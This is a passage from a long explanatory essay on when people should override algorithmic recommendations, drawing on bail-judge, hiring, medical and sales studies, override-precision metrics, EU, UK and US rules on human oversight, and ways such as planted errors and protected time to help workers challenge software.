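The best argument for discouraging overrides is that most people make worse decisions when they override a good algorithm, and managers can't easily tell who the exceptions are. A claims manager who believed this might tell his officers to accept the software's recommendations, even though the mistake on the burst-pipe claim would then go uncorrected. He would expect the other overrides to cost the insurer more than that one saved.

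Laboratory research supports him. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019). People who received an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people without it, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) draws on several such experiments and concludes that people usually misjudge when to depart from the advice.

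### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The strongest evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), which studies 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and criminal record, then recommends release or detention. Judges may override it for any reason.

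The 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of them. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. On average, their choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had picked defendants at random.

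These are estimates because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this in four steps:

1. They held the release rate constant. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, they compare her with the algorithm releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is merely stricter or more lenient than the algorithm, but ranks defendants in the same order, comes out level with it.
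2. They used the rota. Which judge hears a case depends largely on the shift, so judges who work at similar times see similar defendants, and some release many more of them than others.
3. They took all defendants up to a given risk score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate. A line through the judges, extended to a release rate of 100 per cent, estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in that group had gone free.
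4. They repeated this for other risk scores, which gave them a figure for the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

As an invented example of the third step, suppose judges who release 80 per cent of a group see misconduct in 12 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 13 per cent. A straight line through these two points reaches 14 per cent at full release.

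In the real data, the line for all defendants reached a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent, while the actual rate among the defendants whom judges released was 15.9 per cent. Releasing everyone would therefore have produced a lower misconduct rate than the judges' selection, but more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, which led to about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, compared with nearly 15 if all had gone free.

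The result depends heavily on the third step. If the researchers had filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible values, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent. But at the lower risk scores at least one judge usually released everyone, so the line didn't have to extend far. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst possible outcomes for the remaining defendants, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. Counting only new violent offences, or weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, gave similar results.

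The average of 2.4 points is the most useful figure for a manager who wants fewer overrides. It already includes the good judges' contribution, so automating every decision at the existing release rates would have reduced misconduct even without their help.

He couldn't easily keep the good judges and restrict the rest, either. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and their experience, politics and legal training did not distinguish them. The only characteristic that helped was a police background, as former officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The judges heard about 610 cases each on average, yet the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify who was good. The differences were still real, since a judge whose misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of her cases was, on average, 0.69 points above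 it in the second half.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm from the rest. The two groups used the algorithm's own inputs in much the same way, but differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

The weaker judges were more willing to detain people who had no telephone number or who had an address in another state, although neither factor was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained real warning signs, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey, weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

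Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing in which a defendant faced charges for a serious violent crime committed while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed.

*Man and machine* treats its findings about the better judges as suggestive, because there were only 62 judges in total. Still, the findings imply that an organisation would lose something by banning overrides, because the better judges' misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's.

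Pressure to follow the algorithm may not improve decisions either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) used a trial of a different bail tool and reached a more favourable view of judges. The judges' decisions were better than the tool's recommendations unless a bad outcome was considered much worse than unnecessary harshness. Angelova and colleagues fixed the release rate, so they tested only whether judges released the right people, whereas the trial also took into account how harsh the decisions were. The tool's recommendations may have been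 harsher than necessary.

### Hiring managers and doctors

Evidence against overriding recommendations predates today's AI systems. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. In an early version of the paper, the researchers judged hires by how long they stayed in the job, which rose by about 15 per cent with testing. The researchers concluded that managers made exceptions because of bias rather than better information, and that firms could gain by limiting managers' discretion. Because the study compares managers with each other, it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

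Research on doctors gives mixed evidence on whether departing from guidelines is a mistake. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. Some departures may therefore reflect expertise.

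### Why a supervisor may never learn whether the machine is better

People could keep making bad overrides simply because they never see the results. *Is your machine better than you?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) models a person who supervises a machine through a series of important decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor wants to make the best choice for each patient and updates her opinion of the machine as results come in. But she finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, because a decision against a biopsy gives her no result to learn from.

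An invented example shows how a doctor can get stuck. She considers only the patients for whom the machine recommends a biopsy but she would not have ordered one. At first she thinks the machine is equally likely to be better or worse than her at these cases. If it is better, 60 per cent of these patients have cancer, and if it is worse, 20 per cent do. She orders a biopsy whenever she thinks the chance of cancer is at least 30 per cent.

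| Results so far | Chance that the machine is better | Chance that the next patient has cancer | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | Biopsy |
| One biopsy, no cancer | 33% | 33% | Biopsy |
| Two biopsies, no cancer | 20% | 28% | No biopsy |

From then on she overrides the machine in every such case, so she gets no more results unless a missed cancer comes to light later. If the machine is better, there is a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that her first two biopsies find nothing and she stops there. Each decision was reasonable given what she knew, but she may never discover that she was wrong about the machine.

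ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release about this research, concludes that people who systematically override an algorithm do not necessarily have an inherent mistrust of machines. A long run of overrides may therefore come from someone who had bad luck early on. The same process can mislead managers, who seldom hear about wrongful refusals.

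### Making salespeople use the tool

A company can get the missing results by requiring people to use a tool for a while. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes a field experiment at an online education company in China, where an AI tool suggested which teacher should give a prospective student a trial class. Sales staff used it for only about 20 per cent of prospective students, mostly those who seemed unlikely to sign up.

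That habit made the tool look worse than it was. Suppose 30 per cent of promising students and 10 per cent of unpromising ones sign up, whoever chooses the teacher. A salesperson who uses the tool only for the unpromising ones sees it succeed 10 per cent of the time and her own choices succeed 30 per cent. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, written by one of the researchers, calls this a vicious cycle, because the poor results give staff another reason to keep the tool away from their best prospects.

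The company divided 171 sales staff into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use the tool, another could not use it, and the third could choose. The tool converted prospective students into customers about as well as people did, with much less manual work. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* reports that requiring staff to use the tool raised their use of it over the following month by 15.8 percentage points, and that they also used it more for promising students.

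The researchers attribute this to learning rather than habit, because those whose sales had improved most while they had to use the tool tended to use it more afterwards. If habit were the reason, everyone in the group should have kept using it to a similar extent.

This is good evidence that some reluctance to adopt AI comes from mistaken beliefs that people will correct when they see fair results. It also shows that a temporary requirement can be useful, in this case one that gave staff their choice back after three weeks. But the experiment measured how much people used the tool, not whether they became better at spotting its mistakes. A poor choice of teacher may lose the company a sale, whereas an insurer that made officers accept every refusal for three weeks would leave some customers without money for repairs. The insurer could instead show officers how past recommendations turned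 out, including the ones their colleagues had accepted.

### Reasons that an accuracy score misses

People also override correct recommendations because they are worried about something that nobody measured. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied IT support workers who resolved some technical problems with their usual system and others with a machine-learning tool that listed the most likely solutions. The researchers could therefore compare each worker's results with and without the tool.

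Only workers with moderate experience resolved significantly more problems when they used the tool. Records of how workers used its suggestions showed that both the least and the most experienced tended to ignore correct advice. Novices mostly lacked the ability to judge or use it. The most experienced workers were best able to notice the tool's mistakes, but in interviews they said they understood the company's complicated systems better than the tool did, and felt accountable for any unintended consequences of accepting its advice.

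The bail judges Albright studied were in the opposite position, since a recommendation seemed to protect them from blame if things went badly. The engineer who would have to repair a second system if the suggested solution broke it may see no protection in having followed the tool. A count of resolved problems doesn't include the damage she was trying to avoid. Still, much of the advice she and her colleagues rejected was correct, and the study doesn't show that accepting it would have broken anything.

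In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) studied restaurant inspectors who overrode recommendations partly to serve other aims of their department. The department gave inspectors lists of restaurants to visit, drawn from the inspectors' own rankings, a simple average of past violations, and a more complex model that also used reviews from the website Yelp.

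In a preliminary draft from 2022, the researchers report that the restaurants the algorithms chose had over 50 per cent more violations than those the inspectors chose, and that the simple average did nearly as well as the complex model. Yet inspectors were half as likely to visit a restaurant that an algorithm had picked as one they had ranked highly themselves.

Inspectors probably didn't override the recommendations out of dislike for algorithms, because the department hadn't told them clearly that algorithms produced the recommendations. They could have had good reasons, such as saving travel time, catching up on overdue inspections or concentrating on serious violations. The researchers checked each of these and found little sign that the overrides had helped, so knowing what an inspector was aiming for doesn't show that the override achieved it.

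In other cases, people disagree with the aim the algorithm serves. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research on sentencing in which judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge may think a nineteen-year-old deserves another chance even if he is more likely to reoffend. Measured by predictive accuracy, her decision would count as a mistake, although she may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that his age mattered more.

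When a manager finds that an officer's overrides are often wrong, he should ask what she was trying to achieve before deciding that she is reluctant to use the software. If she gives another aim, such as protecting customers who would be harmed by a delay, he can check whether her overrides serve it.

### Two officers with the same override rate

In an invented example, Amira and Neil each handle 500 claims. The software recommends paying or refusing each one, and 50 of its recommendations are wrong. Each officer overrides 40 recommendations. Because there are only two answers, overriding a correct recommendation always creates an error.

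| | Amira | Neil |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that correct an error | 30 | 6 |
| Overrides that create an error | 10 | 34 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 44 |
| Errors in the end | 30 | 78 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Override precision | 75% | 15% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 12% |

If Amira and Neil had accepted every recommendation, each would have had 50 errors. Amira's overrides removed 20 errors, and Neil's added 28. A cap on overrides, or a manager who looked only at the override rate, would treat the two officers identically.

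When both kinds of error cause equal losses, overriding is worthwhile only if precision is above 50 per cent. When the losses differ, the threshold depends on the loss from refusing a valid claim (c₁) and the loss from paying an invalid one (c₂), as it did for a single decision. Overriding refusals is then worthwhile when precision is above c₂/(c₁ + c₂).

If paying an invalid claim costs the insurer three times as much as refusing a valid one, officers who override refusals must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for their overrides to be worthwhile, so Amira would only break even. If wrongful refusals cost more than about six times as much as wrongful payments, even Neil's overrides of refusals would be worthwhile. Managers and officers who disagree about overriding may be disagreeing about these costs.

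Precision alone doesn't show whether Neil is reluctant to use the software. A purely reluctant officer would override right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. Amira overrides 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of the right ones. Neil overrides 12 per cent of the wrong ones and 8 per cent of the right ones, so whether a recommendation is right makes little difference to whether he overrides it.

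But Neil may be trying hard and looking at the wrong things, like the judges who worried about missing telephone numbers. His notes would help the insurer tell the difference. If he cites something specific in each file, he is challenging carefully but badly, and the insurer could teach him which details matter. If he keeps writing that the software can't be trusted, he is probably reluctant, and seeing its results might change his mind.

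### When results are missing, scarce or late

Amira's manager can't fill in the table from ordinary records. He may learn that an override was wrong when a payment turns out to be fraudulent, but he rarely learns about the wrong recommendations that she accepted. To estimate how many there were, he needs somebody to re-examine a random sample of claims, including ones on which the officer and the software agreed, without knowing what either decided.

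Even then, a small sample won't reliably show which officers miss more errors. Amira and Neil each accepted 460 recommendations. Amira's included 20 wrong ones and Neil's 44. Checking 46 from each officer would find about two errors for Amira and four for Neil, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The insurer would learn more by combining the samples to estimate how many errors the whole office misses. It should also allocate claims at random where it can, as the court's rota roughly did, so that officers' results are comparable.

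Overrides are easier to judge because there are fewer of them to check, but the manager still has to wait for enough of them. After 50 claims, an officer who overrides 8 per cent of recommendations has made only four overrides. If Amira is right 75 per cent of the time, there is about a one-in-four chance that no more than two of her four were right. If Neil is right 15 per cent of the time, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least two of his four were right. With 40 overrides each, the gap between them is too large for luck to plausibly explain.

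Waiting causes its own problem when some mistakes come to light sooner than others. Suppose that Amira's ten mistaken overrides were all refusals, and the customers complained within weeks. Neil's 34 were all payments on invalid claims, and after three months the insurer has discovered only five. If it counts all the other overrides as correct, Amira's precision is 75 per cent and Neil's appears to be 88 per cent. To avoid rewarding the wrong officer, the manager should compare payments and refusals separately, and wait long enough for most mistakes of each kind to come to light.

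## Rules and practices meant to protect a challenge

Laws on human oversight mostly give the person overseeing an AI system the power to reject its recommendations, but few limit how a manager may treat that person afterwards. For example, an insurer could train a claims officer and give her an override button, but still cut her bonus for using it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems. They must design each system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

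- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider.

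Competence and training help the officer notice an error, and authority lets her act on it. The word "support" comes closest to covering her manager's behaviour, but the Act doesn't define it, and neither article mentions bonuses, performance reviews or retaliation. A lawyer could argue that an overseer who loses pay whenever she overrides the system has no real authority. The Act's whistleblower protection covers people who report breaches of the Act, which is different from overriding one recommendation.

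No court has tested that argument, because these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Even then, the claims officer's software would probably fall outside these two articles. The list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims for burst pipes. It also covers systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers. If the insurer bought an AI system that rated officers by their overdue files, that system would be high-risk, and the claims officer's manager might well be the one overseeing it.

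*Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for relying on awareness of automation bias and for making providers mainly responsible for raising it. Providers can warn users about the bias, but they don't control working conditions that may contribute to it, such as weekly targets for closed files.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

British data protection law covers a wider range of decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment, contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

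The *Guidance on AI and data protection* from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, explains what makes human involvement meaningful. The regulator has been revising it to reflect the new Act. Reviewers must do more than routinely apply the recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh it alongside other information. If they usually agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated.

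The guidance also tells organisations to give staff appropriate incentives and support to override a system when necessary. This addresses managers' influence more directly than the AI Act does, because incentives include bonuses. But the rights belong to the customer. If the insurer punished its officer for holding the file, the customer could argue that nobody had meaningfully reviewed her claim, while the officer would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

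### Protecting health workers who override AI

Two American bills would have regulated managers' conduct directly, but neither is law. The nurses' union in California co-sponsored one of them, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026). Its June version would have banned employers from retaliating against workers who provide direct patient care "based solely on" a worker's decision either to override or to follow clinical decision software.

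The word "solely" would have left managers an easy defence. If a hospital marked down a nurse for overriding an alert and also for being slow, it could say that the override wasn't the only reason.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he called the "solely based on" standard impractical and said that the labour commissioner, who would have heard complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* raises a different objection, that the bill would bar action against a worker even when a patient is harmed. The June text did preserve the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, but a hospital would have had to show that it was punishing poor care rather than the override.

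The bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system caused the harm. This clause addressed the moral crumple zone. Without the clause, a nurse could be punished for overriding a system and blamed for not overriding it.

Newsom signed two related bills. AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. Professional boards enforce it, and Holland & Knight mention no ban on retaliation in their summary. SB 947, which covers employers in general, bars them from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone from 1 July 2027. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, which can include a supervisor's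 review. A manager who had already marked an officer down for her overrides could therefore supply that evidence himself.

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), goes further. Introduced in October by Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, it would forbid health employers to take adverse action against a professional for overriding an AI output in line with the bill's rules. Adverse action includes a bad performance review, a lost promotion and a more burdensome schedule. The professional must judge the override appropriate for the patient at the time, so she would keep the protection if the override later proved mistaken. Fines could reach $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeated one.

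The bill also covers people who decide on coverage for health plans. It would probably have protected naviHealth's care coordinators when they approved more days than the algorithm forecast. It would not protect the claims officer who handles burst pipes.

One clause of the bill would require employers to prohibit the sharing of override data about an identifiable professional, except to inform patients or for legal proceedings. A supervisor who can't see a nurse's override data can't punish her for overriding the AI often, but also can't find out whether her overrides are usually right. The bill lets employers review how well the AI performs and doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear how much a supervisor could see.

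ModernAction's campaign page *Right to Override Act* lists the bill as in committee with no vote scheduled. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

Evidence of retaliation against health workers is weaker than the bills might suggest. MeriTalk reports that Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who can't override clinical software without permission, but this is a politician's account of what workers told him. Unions could also negotiate protection in their contracts, and they are already in conflict with employers over AI. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that nurses picketed Kaiser hospitals over it in September 2026.

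### What the EU's data protection supervisor recommends

The European Union briefing on human oversight contains more about managers than the AI Act does, though it isn't binding and offers no legal interpretation. It rejects twelve common assumptions about automated decisions, several of which concern people in the officer's position.

One safeguard is to give operators the authority to decide. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied.

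Another safeguard is to give operators suitable ways to override the system. Clerks in Poland's job centres were formally allowed to change a person's profile, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Protecting the clerks from their managers wouldn't have been enough if the managers still feared that scrutiny.

The briefing also disputes that operators know what to do and can do it. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scored the risk of domestic violence. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was watching television on her phone. She was at fault for being distracted, but investigators also found that Uber's system did too little to keep her attention on the road.

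Finally, operators may not share the aims of the check. The briefing describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending received recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system's recommendations, and they tended to put the company's interests first, even when nobody had stated those interests.

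Explanations don't reliably solve these problems. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

The briefing recommends that organisations provide stable working conditions, enough time for each review, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. After an accident, they should look for causes throughout the organisation instead of blaming the operator. The briefing states that operators can act independently only if they don't fear "implicit or explicit consequences" for overriding the system. External auditors should check whether the culture encourages challenge.

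These are sensible aims, but the briefing doesn't explain how an auditor would detect a manager who quietly gives worse reviews to people who override the AI. A high rate of agreement wouldn't be proof. Police in Spain followed a domestic-violence tool in 95 per cent of cases, which could reflect a good tool, automation bias or fear. An auditor would need to compare officers who handled similar files and whose challenges were equally good, and check whether those who challenged more often got worse reviews.

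### What people have to answer for

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in a simulated flight task with students. Participants tracked a target and watched gauges while a computer gave them alerts about problems and instructions for what to do. The computer was sometimes wrong, but the gauges were always right.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) reports an experiment in which people with a computer's help responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events that it failed to flag, while people without it responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, people followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

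*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) describes an experiment in which some students were told that they would later have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how fast they responded or how well they tracked the target. Another group wasn't accountable for anything in particular. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking didn't have this benefit.

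A weekly target for closed files makes the officer accountable for her speed. If the result carries over, the insurer could reduce automation bias and help her notice more errors by holding her accountable for accuracy instead.

But this finding may not carry over to the officer's situation. The students answered to a researcher with no stake in the computer, and their careers didn't depend on the conversation. They could also confirm an error by looking at a gauge, while the officer has to interpret a hospital letter. An earlier study by the same group, with 25 airline pilots, found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

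There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with a modern AI system. Almog's Upwork experiment comes closest, because workers made more mistakes when they had to answer for their reliance on the AI as well as their accuracy. The added accountability weakened their attention to accuracy, or at least their willingness to act on it.

### Intervening without shutting the system down

A stop button is a crude way to act on a doubt. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* notes that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and expensive. Intervenability means designing a system so that people can change what it does for one case or a limited time, after which it resumes normal operation.

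The chapter gives the example of lorry drivers who switch off an automatic brake because it reacts to cars joining the motorway. Some forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the brake briefly and then restored it would let drivers avoid these reactions without the risk of leaving the brake off.

For decisions about individual cases, the chapter describes six levels of intervention, which require increasing mental effort:

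1. Reject the output until new information arrives or a deadline passes.
2. Change the decision for this case.
3. Change the data, thresholds or rules for this case.
4. Change them to see what difference it makes.
5. Change them temporarily for certain future cases.
6. Intervene in several connected cases, taking account of side effects.

The claims officer is at the first level. Her software could record the hold as an intervention, show the reason ("awaiting confirmation of hospital dates"), notify her colleagues that it is in force, and remind her when it expires. At the fourth level, she could remove the days in hospital from the reporting delay and see whether the system still recommended refusal. That would give her better evidence for an override than a general doubt.

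This makes it easier for a worker to act on a doubt and can help a manager understand that doubt. Like Toyota's cord, it lets a worker raise a problem without first deciding to halt everything. But the chapter stresses that many employees will dare to reject an output only if their organisation backs them. Managers have to decide who may intervene and when, and employees need to know that supervisors and colleagues will recognise a useful intervention.

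Complete intervention interfaces of this kind don't exist yet, so nobody has tested whether they improve decisions. According to the chapter, laboratory tests are difficult because people need to intervene mainly in rare situations that researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce. The interface could also become another source of surveillance, because a manager who can see every hold, changed threshold and experiment has more to count against an officer than one who sees only overrides.

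### Recording reasons for agreement too

Even under some proposals meant to protect human judgement, people would give reasons for disagreeing with the system but not for agreeing with it. The intervenability chapter recommends comments on why people intervened, and the European Union briefing suggests that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output.

If the insurer asked for a note whether officers agreed or disagreed with the recommendation, disagreeing would no longer take extra work. Officers might also notice more errors, because they would have to find support in the file before agreeing. A two-minute note on each of 300 files a week would take ten hours, so notes on a random tenth, which would take one hour, might be enough. The software could select these files beforehand but ask for the note only after the officer had decided. Otherwise, officers could read those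 files carefully and rush the rest.

The evidence for requiring written reasons is indirect, because Skitka and colleagues' students did better when they expected to justify their accuracy but didn't write reasons for each decision. In an office, notes can quickly turn into stock phrases such as "consistent with policy", and an officer could ask an AI tool to write them. If she is asked which document would have changed her mind, it is harder to answer without opening the file, although a good enough tool could fake that answer too.

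### Judging the reasoning before the result

A manager who reads an officer's reasoning before learning the outcome is less likely to treat bad luck as bad judgement. This should help at the third step, when he decides whether to uphold a challenge. It should also reduce the penalty an officer expects if she turns out to be wrong.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) supports hiding the result of a decision from the people who evaluate it. Participants rated the same medical decision more highly when it turned out well, even though the decision-maker had the same information in both cases. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) found that people made better judgements if they had to justify how they reached them than if they answered only for results. Neither study involved AI.

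Hiding the outcome wouldn't remove a penalty for disagreeing with the software. In the bonus experiment, managers reportedly paid people less for overriding the software even when they were right. The insurer could therefore also hide where each recommendation came from and ask a manager from another team whether the file better supports payment or refusal, although in a small office the manager might still guess the source.

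Judging people by the reasons they give also favours those who write well. A bail judge could explain clearly why a missing telephone number worried her, even though it predicted little. Once there are enough results, the manager still has to compare the reasoning with them, including with override precision.

### Testing the check with planted errors

An organisation can insert known errors into the work to test whether the human check catches them. Because it already knows the right answer, it can tell when an officer has accepted a wrong recommendation, which ordinary records don't show.

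Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Rare targets are easy to miss. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked for tools in artificial images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Planting errors could make officers expect them, but adding 20 to a batch of 1,000 files that already contains 50 wrong recommendations wouldn't make errors much more common, so the main benefit would be measuring how often officers catch them.

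A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors an officer catches. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. The insurer would get a more precise estimate by combining results for the whole office. It could also test whether managers uphold officers' challenges by not telling the managers which files were planted. A second team would need to intercept any planted errors that officers missed before a customer was wrongly refused.

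Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. If they are cruder, officers will learn to spot them and still miss the hospital letter. If officers lose pay for every planted error they miss, the safest course is to challenge everything, so the test must also count how often they challenge sound recommendations. Officers may reasonably resent a secret test, and if managers use it for discipline, it could damage the trust people need to raise doubts.

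### Time that doesn't count against the target

Protected time helps people notice errors and makes it easier to act on them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways of making people pause. In their online experiment, 199 participants changed ingredients in meals with an AI system's help. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These participants relied on wrong advice less than those who simply received an explanation with it, but they tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

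Protected hours have a limited effect. If Colin, who spends eight minutes on a file, received five protected hours a week, he could spend an extra twelve minutes on each of 25 files. With 5 per cent of recommendations wrong, 25 files chosen at random would include one or two errors. If the insurer could direct him to files with a 20 per cent chance of error, the 25 would include about five, and at Ruth's success rate he would correct about four.

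An office with a backlog will be tempted to use the protected hours to close files. A minimum time for keeping each file open is easier to enforce, but officers can leave a file open without reviewing it.

### Giving credit for a good challenge

Public recognition should make people more willing to act on a doubt. In the worker's model, it raises b, the credit for being right. The harsher office's threshold was 0.83, with a penalty of 4 for a mistaken challenge and a credit of 1 for a correct one. Raising the credit to 2.5 would lower the threshold to 0.67. Cutting the penalty to 1 would lower it to the same level without public recognition.

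Recognition and protection from punishment would feel different to an officer, because recognition comes only if somebody learns that she was right, while a manager can promise in advance not to punish a reasonable mistake. The intervenability chapter recommends recognition from peers and supervisors but doesn't test it. Research on employee voice makes it plausible that managers' reactions influence who speaks up next, but it doesn't show that praise increases the share of errors officers catch.

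A prize for the most overrides would reward Neil as much as Amira. A prize for the most errors caught would favour whoever received the worst recommendations, and might encourage officers to save up known faults instead of reporting them. Almog's workers overrode good advice because they wanted to look confident, and public praise for independence could encourage more of that. Managers could instead describe a case at a team meeting and explain what the officer noticed, sometimes choosing a careful challenge that turned out to be wrong.
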